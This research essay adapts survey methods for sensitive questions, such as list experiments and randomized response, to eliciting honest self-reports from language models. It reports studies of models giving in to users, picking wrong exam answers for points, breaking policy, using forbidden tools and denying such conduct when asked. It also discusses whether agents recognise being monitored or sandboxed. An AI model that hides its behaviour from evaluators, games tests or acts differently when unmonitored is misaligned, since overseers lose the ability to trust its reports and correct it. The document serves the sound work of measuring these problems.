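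To apply the method to a model, write $a(d)$ for the share of "yes" answers when the model perceives a push of strength $d$. A negative $d$ means a push toward "no", and $d = 0$ means no push at all. If a stronger push toward "yes" never reduces the share of "yes" answers, then

$$a(d_-) \le a(0) \le a(d_+)$$

where $d_-$ and $d_+$ are the two deliberate pushes. The value in the middle is the one the researcher wants. Asking a neutrally worded question may not reveal it, since even that wording may hint at an expected answer.

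Suppose a researcher runs many copies of one session and asks the agent in each whether anyone monitors its work. In this invented example, the agent answers "yes" 90% of the time when the user says "I assume someone reviews these sessions", 70% of the time when the question is neutral, and 20% of the time when the user says "Nobody looks at these, right?" The share of "yes" answers without any pressure then lies between 20% and 90%. Because that range is so wide, the 70% is weak evidence about the agent and mostly reflects the wording of the question.

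Answers can have narrow bounds and still be false. An agent that always said "yes" would have bounds of 100% and 100%, but it would be wrong in every unmonitored session. The researcher therefore also has to ask the three questions in unmonitored sessions, where the true answer is "no". If the agent said "yes" in 15%, 5% and 1% of those sessions, the bounds would be 1% and 15%, which don't overlap with the 20% to 90% from monitored sessions. Without pressure, the agent would say "yes" at least 5 percentage points more often when someone was monitoring it, so its answers would carry some information about monitoring even though they're sensitive to wording. If unmonitored sessions also gave 90%, 70% and 20%, the answers would depend on the user and not on the monitoring.

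The method fails if a push backfires. Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview pushes back when an interviewer seems too biased. A user who insists that nobody is watching may seem to be planning misuse or testing the model, and a safety-trained model might respond by stressing that it is monitored. Pushes in either direction could then produce results above the unpressured answer. Researchers can look for this by using pushes of several strengths and checking that the answers keep moving in one direction.

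The pushes must also be at least as strong as any hint in the neutral question, but not so strong that they become orders. Most models would obey "Please say that you are unmonitored", which would produce useless bounds of 0% and 100%. Instructed faking is a separate technique with a different purpose.

### Expectation or information

A user may know more about the sandbox than the model does. A Codex user, for example, controls the sandbox mode, so if they write "I turned the sandbox off", the model has good reason to change its answer.

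Bayes' rule shows how far the answer should move. Suppose 60% of sessions have a sandbox, and users write that sentence in half of the sessions without one and in 5% of the sessions with one. Before the user says anything, the odds of a sandbox are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Afterwards they are

$$1.5 \times \frac{0.05}{0.50} = 0.15$$

which is a probability of about 13%. A model that lowers its estimate from 60% to 13% is reasoning correctly. One that drops to 1% has given the user too much credit, and one that stays at 60% has ignored a useful fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes work by Atwell and colleagues that measured sycophancy in this way and found that models moved further toward users' beliefs than the evidence justified.

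For a real conversation, nobody knows the exact rates to put into the formula. Researchers can get around this by changing the conversation so that using information and pleasing the user would lead to different answers:

| Change to the conversation | Model that uses the statement as information | Model that tries to please the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user is guessing instead of having set up the session | Moves less | Moves about as much |
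| The user states a hope instead of a belief | Hardly moves | Moves |
| The model has just read the actual setting | Hardly moves | Moves |
| The answer goes to a log that the user will never see | Moves as much | Moves less |

Real models probably do some of both, so the size of each difference matters more than whether it exists. When comparing a guess with first-hand knowledge, a researcher could also put the claim in a configuration file instead of the user's message. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats deference to a source and agreement with a user as separate tendencies, so a model may show one without the other.

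The cleanest of these designs has the model read the setting first, which follows a rule already used in sycophancy research. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophancy only when the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for sycophancy. A sandbox test would also need a setting that the user can't change. Otherwise, a user who says "it's off now" could be reporting a real change made after the model read the file.

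Claims about a model's inner life can't meet that standard because no ground truth is available. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the model denied being conscious in 92.0% of cases when the prompt had already stated that it has no inner life, and that sensitivity to such framing increased during training. The paper interprets the denials as compliance. That may be right, but the model could equally have accepted the prompt as information, as a model might when told about a sandbox it can't inspect.

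*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) came closest to separating the two in an agent. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. With each action, the model rated how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7. Some runs included a tool that supposedly reset the model's internal state, for use when the model noticed "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

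After the models used the reset tool, their strain ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the runs succeeded. GPT-5.1, which had already rated its state as fairly comfortable, fell by 0.38 points and Gemini by 1.52. A tool that only checked the system's status had little or no effect on GPT-5.1 and Claude. Some of the drop could be an artifact, because the description told models to use the reset when strain was high, and unusually high ratings tend to fall back anyway. But this doesn't explain why ratings were also lower over the whole session in runs with the reset tool than in runs with the status tool.

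The reset tool's message still looked like information, and a model cannot check whether something has cleared its internal state. The models may therefore have believed the message rather than tried to flatter anyone. Szeider addressed this with further runs in which the system prompt said that such language was cosmetic and told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions succeeded. Ratings fell in two of the four models even though the prompt had removed the reason to believe the message.

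The same control would work for a question about sandboxes. A researcher could tell the model that a coin toss decides whether the user's message says the sandbox is on or off, and then ask the model which it is. The message would then give no information about the setting, so if the model's answer still followed the message, the model would be responding only to the wording.

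## How surveys of people handle sensitive questions

In the first National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of the American respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. One meta-analysis of drug surveys found that 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) cites both figures in a review of 30 years of attempts to get more honest answers.

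### Why people misreport

Blair and colleagues prefer the term *sensitivity bias* to *social desirability bias* because people also adjust their answers out of fear of fines or violence. Under their *social reference theory*, respondents do this only when four conditions hold. They have in mind someone whose reaction matters to them, such as the interviewer, a spouse, the government or themselves. They also believe that this person or institution can learn their answer, at least roughly, that it prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one will have bad consequences.

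All four conditions plausibly hold when a pollster asks Russians whether they voted for Vladimir Putin. But how sensitive a question is can vary by country. In the Philippines, selling one's vote is illegal but the authorities rarely enforce the law, which may be why answers to direct questions about it show little bias there.

The theory distinguishes deliberately altering an answer from misremembering. Some people who wrongly say they voted are remembering an earlier election, and promising them secrecy won't correct that mistake. The theory also assumes that each respondent has a single true answer to hide, which may not be true of a language model.

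### List experiments

A *list experiment* hides each person's answer in a count. After Kenya's 2007 election, the political scientist Eric Kramon surveyed 1,927 Kenyans about vote buying. One random group heard four harmless statements, for example that politicians had put up posters in their area. They said how many were true, but not which. A second group heard the same four plus "You received money from a party or politician." A third group heard the same four plus a statement that they had voted for someone because of such a payment.

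The four harmless statements should be true equally often in every group, so any difference in the average count comes from the fifth:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_{\text{long}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{short}}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. The published counts average 1.73 for the short list, 1.93 for the list about receiving money and 1.97 for the list about being swayed by it, so the estimates are about 20% and 23.5%. When Kramon asked directly, the share who reported receiving money was similar to the list estimate, but the share who reported being swayed was clearly lower. Kenyans were apparently more willing to admit taking the money than being swayed by it.

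The two estimates also show how imprecise the method is. Payments can't have swayed more voters than received them, yet the estimate for voters swayed is higher. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

The formula assumes that there is no *design effect*, meaning that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others. It also assumes that nobody lies, so everyone for whom the sensitive statement is true counts it.

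People are most tempted to lie when their true count is at either end of the scale. In the ceiling problem, a Kenyan whose true answer is "five" might say "four" to avoid revealing that they took money. The floor problem arises when the embarrassing answer is "no", because a count of zero reveals it. Researchers reduce both problems by mixing common statements with rare ones, and by choosing statements that are seldom true of the same person. For example, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, put paying union dues on the same list as giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement.

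Researchers can partly test the assumptions, and the list that Rosenfeld and colleagues used in Mississippi failed such a test. Among people who heard four statements, 2.0% said that all four were true, while 5.0% of those who heard the same four plus a sensitive one said that all five were. Anyone who says all five are true is also saying that the first four are, so the second figure should not exceed the first, and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Of the 166 list experiments that Blair and colleagues could check, 160 passed a test of this kind, though researchers may be less likely to publish the ones that fail.

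The technique's main cost is precision. Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents, 500 per list, the counts have a variance of 1 in each half, and the true rate is 20%. The standard errors are

$$SE_{\text{list}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}} \approx 0.063$$

$$SE_{\text{direct}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or 6.3 percentage points against 1.3. The direct question may be biased, however, so a fair comparison has to combine bias with random error. The usual measure of total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. If the list is unbiased, it has the lower total error only when the direct question's bias $b$ satisfies

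$$b > \sqrt{0.063^2 - 0.013^2} \approx 0.062$$

which is about 6 points. Blair and colleagues used typical values from real surveys and got a similar threshold, 5.5 points with 1,000 respondents and 4 points with 2,000. They calculate that a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

Bias of that size is less common than the popularity of the method suggests. Blair and colleagues compared list and direct estimates in 264 experiments and concluded that the bias is typically under 10 points:

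| Subject | Direct estimate minus list estimate (points) |
|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | +14 |
| Having voted | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 |
| Selling one's vote | −8 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | −8 |

The racial prejudice figure would mean that people exaggerate their prejudice, the opposite of what sensitivity bias would produce, but it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The bias also varies widely around the averages. For vote buying, the authors expect most new studies to find a bias between 25 points of underreporting and 8 points of overreporting.

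They estimate that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Comparing two groups takes even larger samples. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between groups only if it exceeds 20 percentage points. A *double list* roughly halves the variance by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to one of them at random.

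These comparisons treat the list estimate as the truth, but it may be wrong. In *The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan (2022) checked both methods against official records of who had voted in New Zealand and London. In both places, people made so many honest mistakes with the lists that the direct question had the lower overall error, even though some nonvoters lied when answering it. The standard checks didn't catch these mistakes.

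### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomized response* in 1965. Each respondent privately uses a chance device, such as a spinner, that selects the statement "I have evaded taxes" with probability $p$ and "I have never evaded taxes" otherwise. The respondent says "yes" if the selected statement is true and "no" if not. The interviewer never learns which statement was selected, so a "yes" may come from an evader or from an honest taxpayer.

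Let $\pi$ be the true share of evaders and $\lambda$ the share of people who say "yes". Evaders say "yes" when the device selects the first statement, and everyone else says "yes" when it selects the second:

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives Warner's estimator:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\lambda} - (1-p)}{2p - 1}$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and 38% of people say "yes", the estimate is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20%.

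The protection is only partial. Of every 100 people in this example, 38 say "yes" and 14 of those are evaders, so a "yes" raises the probability that someone is an evader from 20% to about 37%. A "no" lowers it to about 10%. Moving $p$ closer to 0.5 would protect people better but make the estimate noisier, and at exactly 0.5 the answers would contain no information.

Other designs work on the same principle. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, give a general formula. If people with the trait say "yes" with probability $a$ and people without it with probability $b$, then

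$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\lambda} - b}{a - b}$$

In Warner's example, $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.3. In a *forced-response* design, people toss a coin. They say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5.

With 1,000 respondents, randomized response has a standard error of about 3.8 points in the tax example, which is lower than the list experiment's 6.3 but three times that of a direct question. Randomized response has a lower total error than the direct question only if the direct question's bias is more than about 3.6 points.

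That calculation assumes people follow the instructions. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies any error in the "yes" rate by 2.5. If one person in ten distrusts the spinner and always says "no", the "yes" rate falls from 38% to 34.2%, and the estimated share of evaders drops from 20% to 10.5%. If one in ten instead answers at random, the estimate rises to 23%.

### The crosswise model and its false positives

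In the *crosswise model*, respondents consider two questions at once, such as "Have you evaded taxes?" and "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?", and report only whether their answers are the same or different. Neither reply sounds like a denial, which removes the temptation to say "no" to everything. Respondents also don't need a spinner. If $q$ is the share of people whose mothers were born in those months, the share who reply "same" is $q\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi)$. This is Warner's equation with $q$ in place of $p$.

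The crosswise model usually gives higher estimates of embarrassing behavior than direct questions do. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, found an average difference of 4.88 points across 141 survey items. Many researchers took such increases as proof that the method works, because they assumed that nobody falsely admits to something embarrassing and that a higher estimate must therefore be closer to the truth.

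Careless answers break that assumption, because random replies pull the estimate toward 50%. If a fraction $r$ of people reply at random, the expected error is

$$r\,(0.5 - \pi)$$

Suppose the true rate is 10% and a direct question measures it correctly. If 12% of people answered the crosswise version at random, the estimate would be 14.8%. The 4.8-point increase would be entirely due to error, and it is about as large as the average increase in the meta-analysis.

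Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested for this by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost nobody has experienced. The crosswise model estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and that 5% had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a donated organ and 2 of 547 reported the disease.

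Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, repeated the test with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, and added a list experiment. The crosswise model's estimates for three such conditions averaged 10.7%. The list estimates averaged close to zero, although the estimate for having a donated organ was 9.6% in the Swiss sample. List experiments can also produce false positives. Wolter and Diekmann cite another study in which one implied that 12% of respondents had been invited to dine with Singapore's prime minister.

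Haste explains some of the false positives. In the Swiss panel, 58% of the crosswise group spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, and those who rushed produced more false positives. Almost no one admitted to clicking at random, so asking people about it did not help correct the results.

The harmless questions also contributed to the false positives. The researchers had assumed from a statistical law that 84.5% of people's mothers live at a house number starting with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65.0% of the Swiss respondents who answered this question directly said their mother did. When Wolter and Diekmann replaced the assumed rates in the formula with measured ones, the students' false positives were no longer distinguishable from zero, while those of the Swiss respondents shrank but did not disappear.

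Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) still defend the method, arguing in *More than random responding* that random answers don't account for all of its gains. Either way, an easy safeguard is to include a question whose true answer is "no" for practically everyone. If a technique finds a substantial rate of "yes" for that question, it is producing false admissions.

### Questions about other people

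Researchers can also ask respondents about someone else. In a 1950 study by the psychologist Mason Haire, people who disliked instant coffee blamed the flavor when asked directly. Haire also showed each shopper one of two grocery lists, identical except that one had instant coffee and the other ground coffee, and asked for a description of the woman who had written it. Nearly half of those who saw the instant coffee list described her as lazy, compared with 4% of those who saw the other.

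Robert Fisher tested a more structured version in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993). Respondents predicted what a typical person would think or do, instead of answering for themselves. These predictions differed from people's answers about themselves on matters where people care about how they look to others, but were about the same on neutral matters. Fisher concluded that respondents were projecting their own views onto the typical person, whose faults they could report without embarrassment.

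Asking respondents about other people's behavior requires no large sample or confusing procedure, but there is no formula for inferring the respondent's own behavior from the answer. An honest taxpayer may sincerely believe that 40% of people cheat on their taxes, and a tax evader or someone who has just read an article about tax fraud may give the same answer. Asking about "people like you" narrows the comparison group, but the answer still mixes the respondent's own conduct with beliefs about others.

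Fisher's neutral questions show that people don't always describe others differently from themselves. But the gap Fisher found on sensitive questions could still come from a sincere belief that others are vainer or less honest than oneself. To tell projection from a low opinion of others, a researcher needs to know what the respondents did and check whether those who cheat give high estimates of cheating by others.

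### Forced choice

A *forced-choice* question offers two statements that sound equally good, or equally bad, and asks which describes the respondent better. Someone who would agree with both "I keep my promises" and "I am kind to strangers" has to pick one, and in the terms of the social reference theory, the listener no longer prefers either answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist Allen Edwards built a widely used personality test this way, pairing statements that people had rated as similarly desirable.

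The matching can fail when the setting changes. "I check my work carefully" and "I make friends easily" may sound equally attractive in general, but an applicant for an accounting job can tell that the first is the better answer. Even so, the method works fairly well. In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis of such tests, Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow found that scores rose only slightly on average when people had something to gain by faking.

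However, a choice between two statements shows only which one describes a person better, not the level of either trait. Suppose one person deserves 5 out of 5 for reliability and 4 for kindness, and another deserves 2 and 1. Both would choose the statement about reliability, and they would get the same results on a test made up of such pairs. Newer statistical models can recover some information about levels from a well-designed set of pairs. But researchers can't use a single pair to estimate how many people evade taxes, which is the kind of estimate the list experiment and randomized response were designed to provide.

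### The bogus pipeline

Most of these techniques make honesty safer, but the one Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in *The Bogus Pipeline* (1971) makes lying seem pointless. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the respondent and tells them that a machine can read their true attitudes from tiny muscle movements. To convince them, the experimenter makes the machine appear to reproduce their answers to an earlier questionnaire, which the experimenter has secretly copied. The respondent then has to guess what the machine will show on the sensitive questions. Someone who believes in the machine expects a false answer to be exposed, which would add the embarrassment of being caught lying to that of the attitude itself.

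In an early experiment by Sigall and Richard Page, white American students described Black Americans less favorably when they thought they were connected to such a machine. Neal Roese and David Jamieson pooled 31 studies in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (1993) and found that the procedure makes people give answers less flattering to themselves.

Most of that evidence assumes that a less flattering answer is a truer one, the same assumption that undermined the crosswise model. A student who trusts the machine more than their own judgment might guess that it will detect prejudice and report some just in case. The procedure also works only by deceiving people, so it fails with anyone who has heard of it, and researchers need a good reason to use it.

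### Checks against known answers

The most informative side-by-side test of several methods comes from Mississippi. In November 2011 the state's voters voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters opposed it, but 57.6% voted against it. Rosenfeld and colleagues later surveyed 2,655 people about their vote, where "no" was the embarrassing answer. Official records showed that these people had voted, and the actual "no" vote across their 19 counties was 65.3%.

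Respondents answered a direct question, and most also answered by one or two indirect methods. The researchers used a list experiment, a forced-response coin toss and an *endorsement experiment*, in which half of one group rated the state's governor and the other half rated him after hearing that he had campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings from the second half would suggest opposition to the amendment.

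| Method | Average error in the "no" share, by county (points) | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −24.9 | 19% |
| List experiment | −18.0 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +2.8 | under 1% |
| Randomized response | +1.5 | 13% |

With randomized response, 68.4% of those who answered said "yes", so the estimated share who had voted for the amendment is (0.684 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 37%. That leaves about 63% against, close to the official result.

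The accuracy may be partly luck. The interviewers had respondents toss a coin twice, once for a practice question and once for the real one. When they later asked how the practice toss had come out, 65% of those who answered said heads. If people had also treated the second coin as heads 65% of the time, the same answers would imply that about 90% had voted against the amendment. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried a different assumption about people who never tossed the coin and got 55%, which is still closer to the truth than the estimate from the direct question. The endorsement result also calls for caution, because the governor's average rating moved by only about 0.1 on a five-point scale and the researchers had to use a statistical model to convert that into a share of votes.

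The researchers chose counties where they expected people to hide their votes, which favored the indirect methods. Höglinger and Diekmann object more generally to checking answers against a total. If some "no" voters conceal their vote while some "yes" voters misreport theirs out of confusion, the two errors can cancel out, and the total can be accurate even though some of the answers are wrong.

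Checks on individuals avoid this, but their results have been less encouraging. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had 6,505 online workers play dice games in which the researchers could measure cheating, then asked them whether they had cheated. Two versions of randomized response, including forced response, produced no less misreporting than a direct question. An interviewer led the Mississippi respondents through the practice question by telephone, which may partly explain why they did better.

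In *Unbiased and Accurate*, Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025) tried to protect respondents' privacy without adding noise. They asked 8,385 young Egyptians, all applicants to job programs meant to discourage irregular migration, whether they planned to go to Europe without official papers. Each person answered a direct question, completed a double list experiment, and marked an answer on an unsigned sheet. They then folded the sheet and mixed it with other people's in a transparent bag, so they could see that nobody would be able to identify their sheet.

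Among men, 8.7% admitted such plans when asked directly, compared with 13.2% using the ballot bag and 15.3% in the list experiment. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, but the list's standard error was 3.4 times as large as the ballot bag's. Among women, the figures were 1.2%, 2.1% and 2.0%. No official record of people's plans exists, so the study can't prove that the ballots were truthful. Agreement between two such different methods is still good evidence that they were, at least for the men. The women's totals match, but their individual answers seem to conflict, since Crépon and colleagues estimate that only 23% of the women who admitted such plans on the ballot also counted them on the list.

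The ballot bag has practical drawbacks. The survey teams lost bags holding about 9% of the answers, though this hardly changed the estimates. The researchers also couldn't match a ballot to the rest of a person's interview, so they printed each respondent's gender and program group on the sheet and used different colors of paper for those who had received a place in a program and those who hadn't.

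The colors let them measure whether the programs worked. According to the ballots, a place in a program lowered the share of men planning to migrate by 5 percentage points, about a third. The list experiment was too noisy to detect any effect. The direct question showed a drop of 2.4 points, about a quarter, even though fewer than half of the men who admitted such plans on the ballot had also admitted them to the interviewer. Men apparently hid their plans at similar rates whether or not they had a place in a program, so the direct answers gave far too low a share but still showed that it fell.

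## List experiments and randomized response tried on models

List experiments on people need thousands of respondents, but a model can answer the same list hundreds of times at little cost. This is one reason *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) proposed using list experiments to find opinions that models hide.

### A list experiment on moral opinions

Chupilkin told Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 that they were answering an academic survey, showed them a list of statements in random order, and asked how many they agreed with. The short list had four statements: the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals, the Earth is flat, and two plus two equals five. The long list added a fifth, saying that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike or discrimination "can sometimes be justified". A placebo version instead added the false statement that the Sun rises in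 the west. For each added statement, Chupilkin compared 100 answers to the long list with 100 to the short one, and also asked about the statement directly, once as a yes-or-no question and once on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100.

| Model | Positive list estimate | "Yes" when asked directly | Average agreement above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four statements | None | None |
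| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four statements | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |
| GPT-5 | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |

The placebo did not change the average count in any model. Chupilkin concluded that Claude and Gemini have approvals that direct questions do not reveal, while GPT-5 answers consistently however it is asked. Chupilkin describes these approvals as "latent evaluative tendencies" that might affect a model's output in some contexts, not as beliefs.

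The difference between Claude's counts and its direct answers may be real, but the list can't have caused it by hiding Claude's response to the added statement. Any model that knows basic science agrees with exactly two of the four harmless statements, so a count of three on the long list means that the model agreed with the added statement, and a count of two means that it didn't. Chupilkin mixed true and false statements to keep counts away from the ends of the scale, where they would reveal a respondent's answers. But a list experiment protects people because the researcher doesn't know which harmless statements are true of them. Here the harmless statements are about common knowledge, such as whether dolphins are mammals, so the researcher already knows which ones a model will agree with.

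Other things could explain why a model would count the torture statement but reject it when asked directly. Safety training may discourage a model from answering "yes" to a question about torture without making it less likely to write "3". The statements are also weak claims, since "torture can sometimes be justified" is true if there is even one conceivable case where it is justified. A model that has just sorted four statements into true and false may read the fifth just as literally. The models also expressed some agreement, on the 0 to 100 scale, with more of the statements than they accepted in the yes-or-no version. A model that agrees at, say, 30 out of 100 has to round that to all or nothing in both the count and the yes-or-no answer, and may round differently in each.

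To help decide between these explanations, the researcher could also show Claude the same five statements and have it mark each one "agree" or "disagree". If Claude still agreed with the torture statement, the surrounding list, rather than the secrecy of the count, would have changed its answer.

The placebo shows that the models did not simply give a higher number for a longer list. However, no model would agree that the Sun rises in the west, so the placebo doesn't test how models count a debatable statement. A better placebo would be debatable but harmless, such as "Skipping breakfast can sometimes be justified", and researchers would also ask about it directly. If the list estimate were higher than the direct answer for breakfast too, sensitivity would not explain the gap.

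The 100 answers also come from one model rather than 100 respondents. In Kramon's Kenyan survey, an estimate of 20% meant about one voter in five, but for a model it would mean that the same model agreed in about one run in five. Chupilkin acknowledges this and describes the results as conditional on the prompt and the sampling settings. The runs often hardly vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a description of a person and an opinion question, and repeated the same prompt 50 times. For 57% of the combinations of description and question, it gave the same answer every time. A narrow confidence interval around such results reflects how consistently a model answers one prompt, and another wording could still produce a different answer.

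Treating runs of a model as people can reverse a known result. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. When Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated the experiment with many runs of one model as the population, the model underestimated agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. Bose attributes this to "population collapse", meaning that the runs agreed with one another far more than people do.

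Finally, all four sensitive statements are moral opinions, which can't be checked the way statements about safety constraints can. Nobody can look up whether Claude "really" approves of mass surveillance, so nobody can tell whether a higher estimate is more accurate. The same weakness hid the crosswise model's inaccuracy for years.

### Tests against measured behavior

Blandfort and Pawar ran a list experiment with their six smaller models on four evaluations: giving in to a user who objects, choosing wrong exam answers for points, breaking airline policy and using forbidden tools. They gave the model a list of four or six things it might do and had it report how many it would do. With 100 runs per condition, they estimated the rate of each sensitive behavior by subtracting the average count without the sensitive item from the average count with it. The correlation between the estimated rates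 and the models' measured rates was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to +0.10.

Random error is unlikely to explain a result so close to zero. Suppose the counts had a variance of 1, as in the earlier example with people. With 100 runs, the average for each condition would typically be off by about 10 points. The conditions shared a control group, so an error there would shift all the estimates equally and leave the correlation unchanged. If the measured rates had a standard deviation of 20 points and the model knew them and counted honestly, the correlation could still have been

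$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.89$$

before allowing for noise in the measured rates. The lists used about half of all the model calls that Blandfort and Pawar spent on predictions, so they did not extend the method to larger models. Their paper doesn't reproduce the wording of the lists, which leaves open whether the harmless items concealed anything.

This result does not contradict Chupilkin's. Chupilkin tested whether a list makes a model admit more, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether admissions are higher in the conditions where the model misbehaves more. A list could raise every admission rate from 0% to 30%, which would count as a discovery under Chupilkin's method, and still not help anyone predict the model's behavior.

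Blandfort and Pawar saw a similar pattern when they rewrote direct questions in informal language or slang, sometimes adding a reassurance that models do this all the time. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B about giving in to users, it either still admitted nothing or admitted it almost every time, depending on the rewrite. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick on questions about using forbidden tools, where slang with the reassurance led it to admit some misuse in 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers correlated with its behavior at about +0.47. With only 23 conditions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.74, and this was the best of at least six wordings. The same prompt did not work on the other models. Across all the versions, pushing models to admit more made their answers track their behavior less well.

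Neither promising the models anonymity nor phrasing questions in the third person reduced their denials at all. Randomized response produced a useful signal in only one model, and only when that model was asked about giving in to users. The correlation was again +0.47, but the researchers first had to use other conditions to determine whether to take the answers at face value or reverse them. They needed this step because some models rate themselves most resistant on the subjects where they give in most.

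The signal came from how often the model gave the answer that could be attributed to chance, not from honest answers protected by chance. The model gave that answer more often for some exam subjects than for others, and the pattern was related to its behavior. The standard formula is useless here because it assumes that the randomizing device, not the respondent, determines when that answer is given. A researcher could still learn to interpret the hedging, but only by first measuring how the model behaves, and the interpretation would not carry over to another model.

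### Nothing hidden or nothing unlocked

A null result like this could mean that the models had no information about their behavior to reveal, or that they had some and the list experiment didn't elicit it.

The other results from Blandfort and Pawar support the first explanation, at least for general questions about behavior. Models do suppress some answers. When asked in general terms about choosing exam answers for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would do so 75% of the time on average. When the description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer, its prediction fell to 0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. But removing the suppression would have recovered little, because the franker answers were hardly informative either. Their correlation with behavior was +0.18 across the smaller models in the tuning data and +0.02 across all twelve entries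 in the final test.

That argument does not apply to facts about a session. An agent that has just read its network settings has the relevant information, but a model asked how often it gives in on law questions may have no information to draw on.

The clearest test of the method is to try it on a model known to be hiding something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* describes suitable open models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which Chinese developers have trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse, deflect or make false claims, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. A researcher could add a censored fact to a list of other historical statements. If the estimate stayed near zero, the method would have failed to detect knowledge the model has, and its null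 results elsewhere would be weak evidence about what models know.

### Whether the premises hold for models

Concealing people's individual answers helps them respond honestly because they worry about who might learn what they said. A model's training rewards or penalizes the text it produces, whether or not anyone could trace an answer back to it. A habit of denial learned this way may persist even when answers are secret, which would explain why anonymity made no difference in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. Larger models may be more sensitive to who will read their answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when Anthropic presented a question as a private note that the operators would not read.

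These methods would do little to protect even a model that cared about secrecy. Randomized response, as Han and Hashimoto describe it, estimates a rate for a pool of respondents. When a researcher questions one model many times, that model is the whole pool, so the estimate is for that model alone.

The loss of protection is quick. Take Warner's design with a probability of 0.7, and suppose the researcher starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has the trait. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. After 14 "yes" and 6 "no" answers, the odds are

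$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{14-6} \approx 220$$

which is a probability of about 99.5%, up from about 37% after a single "yes".

Randomized response requires a chance device whose result only the respondent knows. A person can toss a coin and keep the result private, but a chat model generally can't. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) shows this with a guessing game in which one player picks a secret five-digit number and scores the other's guesses. In five games, ChatGPT's voice mode claimed every time to have picked a number, but in every game its scores contradicted one another.

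Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that such a model's only record of a conversation is the text. The text fully determines the intermediate results stored in the hardware, and chance enters only when the model picks the next word. A number that the model has "in mind" but never wrote down does not exist. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave the same account when pressed, and said its claim to be thinking of a word had been role-play.

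Reasoning models can partly avoid this problem by writing down the result of a coin toss in hidden reasoning before they reply. Many systems discard that reasoning between turns, which makes the guessing game unworkable, but randomized response needs the result for only one reply. The developer can usually read the reasoning even if the user can't, so the result isn't private from the party with the most power over the model.

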